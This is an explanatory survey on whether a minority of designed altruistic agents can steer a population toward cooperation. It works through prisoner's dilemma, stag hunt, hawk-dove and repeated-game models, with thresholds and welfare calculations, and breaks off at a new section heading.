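# Can a small minority of agents with designed altruistic preferences steer a population toward cooperation?

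## The question and the games it is asked about

In a social dilemma, each participant does better by acting selfishly, but all of them would be better off if everyone cooperated. Examples include fishing fleets that overfish a shared sea and drivers who all crowd onto the same fast road. Governments usually respond by changing the rules for everybody, with taxes, quotas or fines. People who build artificial agents have another option, which is to make some of the participants care about the payoffs of others and put them among people or machines whose preferences nobody can alter.

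It is not obvious whether the others then behave differently. A *designed agent* is one whose preferences or strategy a designer has chosen. Every other member is an *ordinary agent*, self-interested by default. The *designed share*, p, is the fraction of the population made up of designed agents, so ten designed agents and ninety ordinary ones give p = 10%.

### The designer's problem in AI research

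AI researchers had stated the problem by the mid-1990s. In 1996 Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, divided the agents of a system into controllable ones, which the designer programs, and uncontrollable ones, which the designer can influence only through the controllable agents. They imagine a warehouse whose designer has programmed the robots to obey traffic laws and return every tool to its place. A new designer then builds a robot that saves time by not returning tools, while still benefiting from the other robots' compliance. Their remedy is to program some of the reliable robots to punish rule-breakers, and to make this known to everyone. This early answer relies on the threat of punishment and involves no altruism. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* instead advises builders of information-sharing systems to include enough cooperative agents from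 the start and to tell users that they are there.

Later work treated preferences as something to design. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that economics, and the AI research that borrows from it, takes an agent's preferences as given because there is no arguing about taste, whereas whoever builds an AI system has to specify its objective. Conitzer offers some remarks, but no theory, on designing only some of the agents. He notes that a party who designs the algorithm behind "one or more agents" has a strong power of commitment and might as well use it. He also cites an argument by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan that people would be unlikely to buy a self-driving car that did not put its occupants first, so selfish cars might prevent more deaths because more people would buy them. The designer therefore cannot choose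 how altruistic the cars are independently of how many are on the road, since fewer people may buy a more altruistic car.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) raises the worry that good preferences may not be enough even when a designer builds every agent. In its example, two agents each choose a quality level from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, and the service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level (2 each if they tie). Both agents care mostly about quality, but each gains by going one step below the other, so the only stable outcome is 0 and 0. The paper also contrasts the economist, who wants to predict agents they don't control, with the AI builder, who needs to bring the players to one good outcome. A designer who controls a minority is in neither position,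 and the paper does not work out that case.

Other researchers do address the question. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, study the smallest version. They control a single learning agent among others they do not control, and ask whether it helps to make that agent care about its partners. Paiva, Santos and Santos (2018), in *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents*, suggest that an engineered minority might tip a large population of humans and machines into cooperation, but their paper is a research agenda, so the claim is a conjecture. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hypernetwork-Based Approach for Optimal Composition Design in Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, treat the question as an optimisation problem. The designer picks the number of controllable agents and the parameters of their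 reward, subject to the condition that each uncontrollable agent is doing the best it can against all the others. Using New York taxi data, they found that controllable drivers were useful only within certain ranges of the total number of drivers, which suggests that the answer depends on the setting as well as on the agents.

### Games, payoffs and welfare

Much of the theory starts from games in which two players each either cooperate or defect. Each player gets a payoff of R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Which game they are playing depends on how these four payoffs rank from highest to lowest.

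| Game | Ordering | Example (R, S, T, P) | Best reply of a selfish player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3, 0, 4, 1 | Defect, whatever the other does |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | 2, −1, 1, 1 | Do the same as the other |
| Hawk-dove | T > R > S > P | 2, 0, 4, −1 | Do the opposite of the other |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or gather mushrooms alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone ends up worse off than if he had gathered mushrooms. In hawk-dove, two animals contest a piece of food. Hawks fight for it, which counts as defection, while doves share it or give way. If both animals are hawks, they injure each other.

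A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection. The stag hunt has two in which nobody randomises, one where both players hunt and one where both gather. Hawk-dove also has two such equilibria, each with one hawk and one dove, and in a large population of randomly formed pairs the stable state is a mixture of hawks and doves. Game theorists call the choices strategic complements in the stag hunt, where cooperation by others makes cooperating more attractive, and strategic substitutes in hawk-dove, where it makes cooperating less attractive.

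How much a designer has to do depends on which of these games the population plays. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), an outside planner gave learning agents extra rewards for cooperating, without changing their preferences. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in the stag hunt, so it can continue after the extra rewards stop. In other games in the same experiments, the planner had to keep giving extra rewards, though only occasionally, to sustain cooperation.

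*Total welfare* is the sum of everyone's payoffs. More cooperation usually, but not necessarily, increases it. Brafman and Tennenholtz give a prisoner's dilemma with R = 0, S = −10, T = 10 and P = −5, in which one cooperator and one defector earn a total of 0, the same as two cooperators. Game theorists often exclude such cases by requiring that 2R exceed T + S. For large populations, *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) uses a set-up close to the designer's question. A fixed share of the population is altruistic and the rest is selfish, and the model tracks both the fraction who cooperate and the resulting total welfare.

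The *public goods game* extends the prisoner's dilemma to groups. Each of n players has some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r, and the players divide it equally, whether or not they gave. When r is between 1 and n, each unit put in is worth r to the group but only r/n to the giver. With four players and r = 2, a player who gives 1 gets back 0.5, so a selfish player gives nothing, even though the group would double its money if everyone gave everything.

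### An altruist still chooses

An altruistic preference is a weight on somebody else's payoff. If an agent's own payoff is π_own and the other player's is π_other, the agent acts to maximise

U = π_own + w × π_other,

where w is the *altruism weight*. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, and at w = 1 it cares about both payoffs equally. Authors scale this differently. Peysakhovich and Lerer multiply the agent's own payoff by 1 − α and the partner's by α, which amounts to w = α/(1 − α), so the agents they call fully prosocial, with α = 0.5, have a weight of 1.

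In a group, the formula doesn't specify whether an agent weighs the sum of the group's payoffs or their average, a choice Peysakhovich and Lerer face in a five-player game. In the four-player public goods game above, giving 1 lowers the giver's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other three players' combined payoff by 1.5. An agent that applies its weight w to the sum of the others' payoffs gives once w passes 1/3. If it applies the weight to their average, which rises by only 0.5, it needs a w above 1. Two designers could therefore both report "w = 0.5" when one has built an agent that gives and the other has built one that doesn't.

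A preference is also different from a strategy. An *unconditional cooperator* (the evolutionary literature calls it a zealot) cooperates whatever others do. A *conditional cooperator* cooperates only with those who cooperate, or when it expects them to. An altruist chooses whichever action its utility favours, given the payoffs and what it expects others to do, and that may well be defection. In their simplest stag hunt experiments, Peysakhovich and Lerer set R to 2 and both T and P to 1. An altruist who is certain that its partner will gather mushrooms will gather too, however much weight it gives its partner's payoff, because hunting alone would hurt it and leave the partner with the same 1 as before. An unconditional cooperator would hunt anyway. Findings about zealots therefore apply to altruists only where an altruist would also cooperate.

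AI systems may not have preferences at all. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) allows the idea that beliefs and preferences drive AI behaviour to be taken literally, as a metaphor, or as a norm. It also notes that measured preferences can depend on the prompt. This is the more practical problem for a designer, because an altruism weight that changes with the wording of an instruction is not under the designer's control.

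### A baseline in which nobody follows

The donation game is the simplest prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator gives up c so that the other player receives b, and a defector does nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are R = 2, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 0. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. An agent with altruism weight w values this change at 3w − 1, which is positive when w exceeds 1/3 (in general, c/b). An agent with w = 0.2 therefore defects even though it is altruistic.

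If a designer gives one agent in ten a weight of 0.5, in a large population where randomly paired strangers play once, the designed agents cooperate. An ordinary agent still defects, because cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and brings it nothing in return, whether or not its partner is an altruist. So 10% of the population cooperates. An ordinary agent earns 0.3 per meeting on average, a designed agent loses 0.7, and the population average is 0.2, a tenth of the 2 that full cooperation would bring. Doubling the share of designed agents doubles cooperation to 20%, but the ordinary agents still defect.

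The outcome has two parts. The *direct effect* is the cooperation that the designed agents supply themselves, and the *indirect effect* is the change they cause in cooperation among ordinary agents. If 20% of a population cooperates and a designer replaces a random tenth of it with agents that always cooperate, overall cooperation rises to 28% even if every remaining ordinary agent behaves as before. Here the direct effect is 10% of the population and the indirect effect is zero, but an experiment that reported only the overall rate would make the rise look like influence on ordinary agents. The indirect effect can also be negative, if ordinary agents respond to the new cooperators by cooperating less.

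Conitzer and Oesterheld's service game also yields zero, but for a different reason. An agent that puts a weight of 0.5 on its partner's payoff does not want to undercut a partner at level 7, since doing so would gain it 1 and reduce the partner's payoff by 3. Two such agents could stay at 7. But if one of them is paired with a selfish agent, the selfish agent goes down to 6. The altruist then does best to match it, the selfish agent goes down to 5, and this continues until both reach 0, just as two selfish agents would.

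In the donation game, adding designed altruists leads no ordinary agents to cooperate, but this result depends on several assumptions. Players meet only once and cannot tell who is designed. Nobody copies a successful neighbour. A selfish agent's best choice does not depend on what others do, and ordinary agents care only about their own payoff. If any of these assumptions is relaxed, ordinary agents may have a reason to cooperate.

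### What each kind of evidence can show

Equilibrium theory can show which outcomes a given share of altruists makes possible or rules out if everyone else responds in their own best interest. When the game is repeated, it can also cover agents that reward and punish. Theorems about congestion can put exact bounds on how much altruistic drivers affect everyone's travel time, and road tests can show whether a few controlled vehicles change how real traffic moves.

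In evolutionary models, agents copy whoever is doing well instead of working out a best reply. These models can show whether cooperation spreads from a fixed core of cooperators, and what share of the population that core must be. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) conclude from this literature and from experiments that small fractions of very simple artificial agents can have a substantial effect on human behaviour. They also acknowledge that the models are highly stylised. For example, the models typically treat artificial agents as independent of one another, but real ones may belong to one company and act together, which bears directly on the designer's problem.

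Experiments can show whether people, who are neither perfectly selfish nor perfectly calculating, respond to planted cooperators. Simulations with reinforcement learners, and more recently with language models that researchers seed into a group, can show what happens when ordinary agents learn or improvise their behaviour. However, results for one training method or model may not hold for another.

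## One-shot games: what altruists change in equilibrium

In the donation game, ordinary agents had no reason to respond to altruists, but in most games they do. If a selfish agent's best choice depends on how many others cooperate, and the other assumptions still hold, a few altruists can lead a whole population to cooperate or cause ordinary agents to cooperate less than before, depending on the payoffs.

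### Two indifference points

The population model in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* yields a threshold for each type of agent. Let u be the fraction of the whole population that cooperates. Against a random partner, a cooperator earns Ru + S(1 − u) on average and a defector earns Tu + P(1 − u). By cooperating instead of defecting, a selfish agent therefore gains

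(R + P − S − T)u − (P − S).

It is indifferent when this is zero, at

u_selfish = (P − S) / (R + P − S − T).

The altruists look at the average payoff of the whole population, which is

W(u) = (R + P − S − T)u² + (S + T − 2P)u + P,

and they cooperate if a little more cooperation would raise it. The slope of W is 2(R + P − S − T)u + (S + T − 2P), so they are indifferent at

u_altruist = (2P − S − T) / (2(R + P − S − T)).

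This amounts to an altruism weight of 1, since an agent with that weight gains exactly the slope of W by cooperating.

The quantity R + P − S − T, which we call δ, equals (P − S) − (T − R). A player loses P − S by cooperating with a defector and T − R by cooperating with a cooperator. If δ is positive, the players' choices are strategic complements, and agents cooperate when u is above their indifference point. If δ is negative, the choices are strategic substitutes, and agents cooperate when u is below it. In the donation game δ is zero, which is why agents there did not react to each other's choices. An agent whose indifference point is below 0 or above 1 makes the same choice whatever the others do.

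### Three games

The table applies the formulas to one game of each type. In the stag hunt, the starting point is the equilibrium in which everybody gathers mushrooms.

| Game (R, S, T, P) | u_selfish | u_altruist | Designed share | Ordinary agents who cooperate | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (3, 1, 6, 2) | −50% | 75% | 10% | 0% before, 0% after | 2 before, 2.28 after |
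| Hawk-dove (3, 1, 4, 0) | 50% | 125% | 20% | 50% before, 37.5% after | 2 before, 2 after |
| Stag hunt (6, 0, 3, 1) | 25% | −12.5% | 10% | 0% before, 0% after | 1 before, 1.14 after |
| Stag hunt (6, 0, 3, 1) | 25% | −12.5% | 26% | 0% before, 100% after | 1 before, 6 after |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agents always defect, and the altruists cooperate as long as fewer than 75% of the population do. If altruists make up 10% of the population, only they cooperate, so the cooperation rate is 10%. The selfish agents' combined gain exceeds the population's net gain, because they earn 2.4 each instead of 2 while each altruist earns only 1.2. The altruists' limit is 75% because, with these payoffs, a cooperator and a defector together earn 7, while two cooperators earn only 6. Average welfare therefore peaks at 3.125 when a quarter of the population defects, slightly above the 3 of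 full cooperation.

Hawk-dove is the discouraging case. Without altruists, half the population cooperates. Replacing a random fifth of the population with altruists, who always cooperate in this game, raises cooperation to 60% if the ordinary agents behave as before. But at 60% a defector earns 2.4 and a cooperator 2.2, so some ordinary agents switch to defecting until cooperation is back at 50%. Altruists then make up 20% of the population and cooperating ordinary agents 30%, down from 40% before the switching. Everyone still earns 2, and measuring only total cooperation would miss the change in the ordinary agents' behavior.

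Ordinary agents fully offset the designed altruists as long as the altruists' share is no more than u_selfish. Above that share, no ordinary cooperators are left to switch, so extra altruists raise the total. The threshold is half the population in this game and a third in the hawk-dove game introduced earlier (2, 0, 4, −1).

### Removing an equilibrium and selecting one

In the stag hunt, an altruist hunts even if it expects everyone else to gather. Hunting alone lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises a gatherer's payoff by 2. Selfish agents hunt only if they expect more than 25% of the population to hunt. Without designed agents, everyone hunting and everyone gathering are both stable, but everyone hunting yields six times the payoff.

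At a designed share of 10%, a selfish agent surrounded by selfish gatherers still does best to gather, so the bad equilibrium survives. Being an altruist in it is expensive, too. A designed agent earns 0.6 and a gatherer 1.2. What has changed is how much optimism an ordinary agent needs. The designed agents already supply 10 of the required 25 percentage points, so the ordinary agents, who make up 90% of the population, have to supply only 15. That is about 17% of them, down from 25%. In general the fraction is

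(u_selfish − p) / (1 − p),

and at a designed share of 20% it is only about 6%.

When designed agents make up more than 25% of the population, the fraction is negative. Their hunting alone makes hunting the better choice for selfish agents, so it is no longer an equilibrium for all selfish agents to gather, and the only remaining equilibrium is for everybody to hunt. At a share of 26%, the direct effect is the hunting of the designed agents, who are 26% of the population, and the indirect effect is the hunting of the selfish agents, who are the other 74%.

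Removing the bad equilibrium is a much stronger result than making the good one easier to reach. Once the bad equilibrium is gone, a designer doesn't need to know what the ordinary agents expect of each other, provided they respond to their incentives. Below the threshold for removing it, the outcome depends on those expectations, and the theory of one-shot games explains little about where they come from. An announcement or a history of successful hunts might be enough to shift them. The thresholds change again if agents imitate successful neighbours instead of working out a best reply, as the evolutionary models show. Whether or not the designed agents reach the threshold, they don't create the hunting equilibrium, which exists without them.

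In other stag hunts, no number of altruists removes the bad equilibrium. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's simplest one, with payoffs (2, −1, 1, 1), a lone hunter does its partner no good, so universal gathering is an equilibrium even when the whole population is altruistic. Altruists still help, though less, because they are willing to hunt once they expect a third of the population to do so (u_altruist = 1/3), while a selfish agent waits for two thirds (u_selfish = 2/3). To remove the gathering equilibrium, a designer would need unconditional cooperators to make up more than two thirds of the population. So before building altruists for a stag hunt, it makes sense to check whether a lone cooperator benefits anyone.

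### Complements and substitutes

Economists had found the pattern in these examples while studying rationality, not altruism. In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985), Haltiwanger and Waldman analysed populations whose members differ in how rational they are. In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989), they compared "sophisticated" agents, who are good at forming expectations, with "naive" ones, who are not. They found that the naive agents have the disproportionate effect on an economy under strategic complements.

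The same reasoning applies to altruists who cooperate whatever they expect others to do. Like naive agents, they don't adjust their behavior, and everyone else adjusts to them. Under complements, the others adjust in the same direction and multiply the altruists' effect, while under substitutes they adjust in the opposite direction and cancel it. Haltiwanger and Waldman's *The Role of Altruism in Economic Interaction* later asked whether altruists or egoists have the disproportionate effect when the two are mixed, and applied the question to the prisoner's dilemma, pollution and blood donation.

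Camerer and Fehr (2006) state in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* that a minority of people who care about others can produce a cooperative outcome if their behaviour gives the selfish majority an incentive to cooperate. A selfish minority can also produce an uncooperative outcome if its behaviour gives everybody else an incentive to imitate it. Fehr and Tyran tested the underlying idea in a laboratory experiment on human groups.

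The second direction is the one a designer is likely to overlook. To see how strong it can be, take a population of mild altruists playing a prisoner's dilemma. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, works out how altruistic an agent has to be before it cooperates, if it believes that its partner will cooperate with probability q. In the notation used here, its altruism weight must be at least

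((P − S) − qδ) / ((T − P) + qδ).

One of Hashidate's examples has R = 1, S = −2, T = 2 and P = 0, so δ = 1 and the required weight is (2 − q)/(2 + q). An agent that expects universal defection needs a weight of 1 to cooperate, and one that expects universal cooperation needs only 1/3. If everybody has a weight of 0.4, universal cooperation is an equilibrium, but these agents stop cooperating if q falls below 6/7. A selfish minority of 15% is therefore enough to make the other 85% defect, even though they are all somewhat altruistic. With a selfish minority of 14%, they could all keep cooperating.

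Substitutes protect against this. If a fifth of the hawk-dove population above always defects, the others cooperate more (62.5% of them instead of 50%) and the total stays at half. In that game, the others offset a saboteur's defectors just as they offset a designer's altruists, so neither group changes the total.

### When nobody knows how altruistic the others are

So far the agents have known the make-up of the population. Hashidate mainly studies players who know their own altruism weight but not their partner's, and who choose according to what they believe about it. Suppose that in the previous example weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and everybody knows this. Two outcomes are then possible. If people expect defection, a player needs a weight of 1 to cooperate, and practically nobody has one, so people defect as expected. If they expect cooperation, the required weight falls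 to 1/3, which everybody meets, so everybody cooperates. The payoffs and the altruism are the same in both cases, and everyone is right about how altruistic people are.

Hashidate doesn't add designed agents, but the same formula shows what effect they would have. When people expect a fraction q of the population to cooperate, a fraction 3q/(2 + q) of the ordinary agents have a high enough weight to do so, which is larger than q unless q is 0 or 1. If even 1% of the population cooperated unconditionally, about 1.5% of the ordinary agents would therefore be willing to join them. That would make more agents willing, and the process would stop only at universal cooperation.

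That result is close to the best a designer can expect, and it depends on assumptions that are easy to doubt, in particular that nobody is selfish. If half of the ordinary agents are purely selfish and the other half have weights spread as before, cooperation without designed agents is zero. Adding a designed share of 10% raises it to 25%, of which 15 percentage points are indirect effect. This may be a more realistic picture of a minority's influence in a one-shot game with complements, where the designed agents bring in those who were already nearly willing to cooperate and the effect then stops spreading.

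With substitutes, mild altruists free-ride on the designed ones. Hashidate's other main example has R = 5, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 1, so δ = −4. If weights are spread evenly between about 0.11 and 1, about 57% of the population cooperates in the only equilibrium. If a designer replaced a random fifth of the agents with unconditional cooperators and the rest behaved as before, cooperation would reach about 66%. In the new equilibrium it reaches only 62%, because an agent that expects more cooperation from others needs a higher weight to cooperate. This offsets only part of the gain, whereas in the hawk-dove game it offset all of it. The ordinary agents here have different weights, so only those close to indifference change their behavior.

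δ is negative in some prisoner's dilemmas that experimenters have used. Hashidate plots four treatments from an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, with T = 7, P = 2, S = 1, and R ranging from 3 to 6. Cooperation rose with R, from 23% to 60%. But δ ranges from −3 to 0, so on this theory a few planted cooperators would not have encouraged the other participants to cooperate, and in the three treatments with negative δ they would have made mild altruists a little less willing.

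Hashidate also reports that when fear outweighs greed, meaning that P − S is larger than T − R, a player cooperates less often the more altruistic its opponent is. This result applies only to the equilibrium in which both players randomise. There, each player must cooperate just often enough to keep the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and a more altruistic opponent is indifferent at a lower probability of cooperation. In the game where the required weight is (2 − q)/(2 + q), an opponent with a weight of 0.5 is indifferent when it expects cooperation with probability 67%, and one with a weight of 0.8 is indifferent at 22%.

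Read as a threshold, this is good news. It is the same thing that happened in the stag hunt, where altruists reduced the amount of cooperation that anyone had to expect before joining in. For a given belief about the partner, Hashidate's own formula implies that a higher altruism weight never makes an agent less willing to cooperate. (Hashidate's proposition about players who know each other's weights goes further and has two selfish players cooperating with certainty when fear outweighs greed. That cannot be right, since defecting is always better for a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma.)

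Hashidate also claims that cooperation based on beliefs breaks down when people don't trust those beliefs. In the model, a player has a best guess about how altruistic others are, but shifts it toward pessimism to guard against being wrong. Less confident players shift it further. In the example with R = 5 and T = 10, the best guess gives a 64% probability that the partner's weight is above a benchmark of 0.43. With moderate doubt this falls to 57%, and with strong doubt to 36% or even 1%. Hashidate treats cooperation as failing once this probability drops below one half.

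The example doesn't support this idea, though it is plausible. Greed outweighs fear in that game, so by Hashidate's formula an agent that expects less cooperation needs a *lower* weight to cooperate, and doubt should make mild altruists more willing. Hashidate acknowledges that this part of the analysis uses a shortcut that ignores how the opponent responds. The idea makes more sense under complements. An ordinary agent who hears that 10% of the population will cooperate, but doesn't quite believe it, may keep defecting even though it would have cooperated had it believed the figure. A designer working below the tipping threshold therefore has to convince ordinary agents that the designed agents will cooperate, as well as supply enough of them.

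### When altruists make things worse

Agents who try to increase total welfare can reduce it. *Altruistic perversity* is an equilibrium with altruists that yields lower total welfare than the all-selfish equilibrium. In *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, Alger and Weibull (2017) likewise conclude from a few standard games that altruism may improve or worsen the outcome.

The main theorem of *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* is that perversity requires W(u) to be convex (valley-shaped). If W is concave (hill-shaped), altruists who switch strategies whenever that raises W move the population towards the maximum, or at worst have their efforts offset, as in hawk-dove. If W is convex, the population can be at the minimum, where the slope is zero and altruists have no reason to switch.

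W is convex when δ is positive, which is also the condition that makes cooperation a strategic complement. Altruists could therefore do harm only in games where one player's cooperation encourages others to cooperate.

The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma with R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20. Universal defection is nearly as good as universal cooperation, but a mixture is much worse, because a cooperator who meets a defector gets 1 instead of the 20 from mutual defection, while the defector gains only 2. Here δ = 18, and u_altruist is 17/36, or about 47%. If 47% of the population cooperates, average welfare is about 16, which is 20% below the 20 that an entirely selfish population would get.

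The equilibrium at the lowest point of average welfare looks fragile, because every altruist wants to cooperate if slightly more than 47% of the population cooperates, and to defect if slightly less does. But the same model also has a more stable bad equilibrium. Suppose altruists make up 50% of the population, and all of them cooperate while all the selfish agents defect. Each altruist strictly prefers to cooperate, because the population is just past the lowest point and more cooperation would raise welfare. Yet average welfare is only 16. The equilibrium in which all altruists cooperate remains worse than universal selfishness until altruists make up more than 17/18 of the population, about 94%. The altruists would do better if they all switched to defection, but none of them can improve welfare by switching alone.

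The 20% figure depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 100 to every payoff changes no one's choices but reduces the percentage loss to about 3%.

In this game, a small minority of altruists does neither harm nor good. Below a share of 47%, the altruists cannot reach the far side of the valley even if they all cooperate. Cooperating would lower welfare, so they defect along with everyone else. The paper proves that a large share is necessary only for the prisoner's dilemma, and "large" there means at least u_altruist, which other payoffs can make small. But the valley is then shallow, because W at its lowest point is only δ × u_altruist² below P. A designed share p can therefore reduce average welfare by at most δp², which is 0.01δ for a share of 10%.

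The same bound holds in a stag hunt if we compare the worst equilibrium with altruists to the worst without them, or the best to the best. The paper's measure instead divides the worst equilibrium with altruists by the best without them. The stag hunt from the table has a gathering equilibrium worth 1 and a hunting equilibrium worth 6, so this ratio is one sixth even with no altruists. A low ratio therefore doesn't show what effect the altruists had.

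So small minorities of altruists mostly don't lower welfare, but only if they weigh both payoffs equally and know what the others are doing. In the game with payoffs of 21, 1, 22 and 20, designing 10% of agents to cooperate whatever the others do lowers average welfare from 20 to about 18.5, and the ordinary agents keep defecting. Excessively altruistic agents do the same damage. By Hashidate's formula, an agent with an altruism weight above 9.5 cooperates even with a partner that is certain to defect, giving up 19 so that its partner gains 2.

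Alger and Weibull's *moralist*, who also cares about what would happen if others acted as it does, can go wrong in a similar way. If it cares about nothing else as much, it will cooperate because 21 is better than 20, even though the others won't follow. A designer can therefore do harm with a small group by making its members too self-sacrificing or too stubborn. The guarantee for ordinary altruists doesn't apply when there are more than two options, as on a road network with several routes, so that case needs the separate theorems on traffic.

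## Repeated play, reciprocity and punishment: what theory predicts

In the games discussed so far, agents choose simultaneously and interact only once, so they cannot respond to a partner's move. When agents can respond to each other, a selfish agent may cooperate because it expects to be rewarded for cooperating or punished for refusing. This can happen even in the prisoner's dilemma, where designed altruists had no influence on selfish agents in the one-shot, simultaneous game.

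### When one player moves second

In an example from Camerer and Fehr, two people each own a good worth 10 to its owner and 20 to the other person. If both hand over their goods, each ends up with 20 instead of 10, but someone who receives the other's good and keeps their own has 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma if they choose simultaneously.

Now let one of them go first. A selfish second mover keeps its good whatever the first mover did, while a *reciprocator* hands it over if the first mover did so and otherwise keeps it. A selfish first mover who cannot tell which type it faces gets 10 by keeping its good. Handing it over brings 20 from a reciprocator and 0 from a selfish partner, so a selfish first mover cooperates once reciprocators make up more than 50% of second movers. In general, their share has to exceed

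(P − S) / (R − S).

In the donation game this is c/b.

A designer needs to supply fewer reciprocators if some ordinary agents already reciprocate. If 40% of ordinary agents do, adding designed reciprocators until they make up 17% of the population brings the total share of reciprocators to 50%. Above 50%, every selfish agent cooperates when it moves first but still defects when it moves second.

Altruists may cooperate unconditionally instead of reciprocating. In the game with the two goods, a second mover with an altruism weight above 0.5 gives away its good even if the first mover kept its own. A selfish first mover then gets 30 by keeping its good and only 20 by giving it away, so it keeps it, however many such altruists there are. An altruistic second mover reciprocates only if its weight lies between (T − R)/(R − S) and (P − S)/(T − P). That range exists only when cooperation is a strategic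 complement. With R = 1, S = −2, T = 2 and P = 0, the range is 1/3 to 1, so a second mover with a weight of 0.5 gives a selfish first mover a reason to cooperate, but one with a weight of 1.5 doesn't.

### Repetition turns the dilemma into a stag hunt

Repetition lets players respond to each other's earlier moves. The best-known conditional strategy is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. If all payoffs in the earlier donation game are halved, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round, mutual defection earns 0, a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets −0.5. If two partners stay together and each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, they play ten rounds on average.

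Two tit-for-tat players earn 10 each over the whole match. Against a player who always defects, a tit-for-tat player loses 0.5 in the first round and nothing afterwards, and the defector gains 1.5. Two defectors earn 0 each. Treated as a single game, the match is a stag hunt with payoffs R = 10, S = −0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0. The formula for a selfish agent's indifference point gives a tit-for-tat share of 0.5/9, or about 5.6%.

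If designed tit-for-tat players make up more than 5.6% of the population, permanent defection by all ordinary agents is no longer an equilibrium, because any one of them would do better by playing tit-for-tat. This threshold depends heavily on the length of the relationship. It is about 0.5% with 100 rounds on average and 50% with two rounds.

This calculation removes one bad equilibrium, but others may remain. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extends the *folk theorem* to players who discount the future. The extended theorem implies that patient players in an endlessly repeated two-player game can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other could force on them. Those outcomes include full cooperation without any designed agents, as well as many worse ones.

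### A known last round and a rare tit-for-tat player

Cooperation is harder to explain when everyone knows which round is the last. Selfish players defect in the last round because no later rounds remain. They also defect in the round before, since nothing they do there can change what happens in the last one, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about whether one player is selfish is enough to break this chain of reasoning.

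They set the payoff to 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. A lone defector gets a, which is more than 1, and a lone cooperator gets b, which is negative, with a + b below 2. One player, Column, thinks that the other, Row, is a tit-for-tat player with probability q and otherwise selfish. Both remember every move, and each adds up its payoffs over all rounds. They then consider a selfish Row with n rounds left, just after Column has cooperated.

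1. If it becomes *common knowledge* that Row is selfish (both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on), the backward reasoning applies. Both players defect until the end and earn 0.
2. A tit-for-tat player never defects against a partner who has just cooperated. If Row does so, it gives itself away, so it earns at most a in this round and nothing later.
3. Column can cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. This earns n if Row is a tit-for-tat player and at worst b if it isn't, so Column can expect at least qn + b. If Column defected in the previous round, it has to make peace first, and its guarantee falls to q(n − 1) + 2b.
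4. A selfish Row can imitate tit-for-tat. Row's total then stays within a − b of Column's, because Row pays back each defection one round later. So Row can expect at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a.
5. By cooperating now, Row therefore gets at worst b in this round and q(n − 2) + 3b − a in the rest of the game. This beats the a from defecting whenever

n > (2a − 4b + 2q) / q.

Until the game gets that close to its end, a selfish Row behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player. Column learns nothing from Row's moves, so its belief stays at q. Column also has good reason to cooperate, since both types are playing tit-for-tat.

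With a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, as in the halved donation game, the bound is 52 rounds at q = 10% and 502 rounds at q = 1%. The result therefore guarantees some cooperation in a 100-round game at 10% but not at 1%. Even at 10%, the players might defect early because each expects the other to. Kreps and colleagues show that early defection on the equilibrium path disappears if we exclude equilibria that are worse for both players than some other equilibrium. Without that restriction, their bounds still limit the rounds with a defection to 166 at q = 10%, however long the game is.

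Kreps and colleagues point out that these bounds are loose. If a = 1.5, b = −1 and Column is certain that Row plays tit-for-tat, the bound allows defection in the last ten rounds, but Column would defect only in the last one. Games of 52 and 502 rounds are therefore safely long enough for cooperation, but shorter games may well be enough.

For a designer, q is the share of tit-for-tat agents in a population whose members cannot tell who is designed. The designed agents then affect even pairs of ordinary agents, because each partner acts as if it might be designed. If designed agents wore badges, two ordinary agents would know that both were selfish and would defect throughout. At a designed share of 10%, an ordinary agent would then cooperate only in the 10% of its matches that were with designed agents. Badges would therefore remove most of the indirect effect in this game. They would be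 useful in the game with the two goods when reciprocators are scarce, because a first mover could hand over its good only to reciprocators.

Cooperation suffers less when a player's selfishness is known privately than when it is common knowledge. Kreps and colleagues consider a case where Column knows that Row is selfish, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row keeps imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling Column, and Column plays along because it profits from the pretence. They extend the argument to longer chains of what each player knows about the other's knowledge, and cooperation survives as long as Row's selfishness is not common knowledge.

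### When the rare player has only a preference

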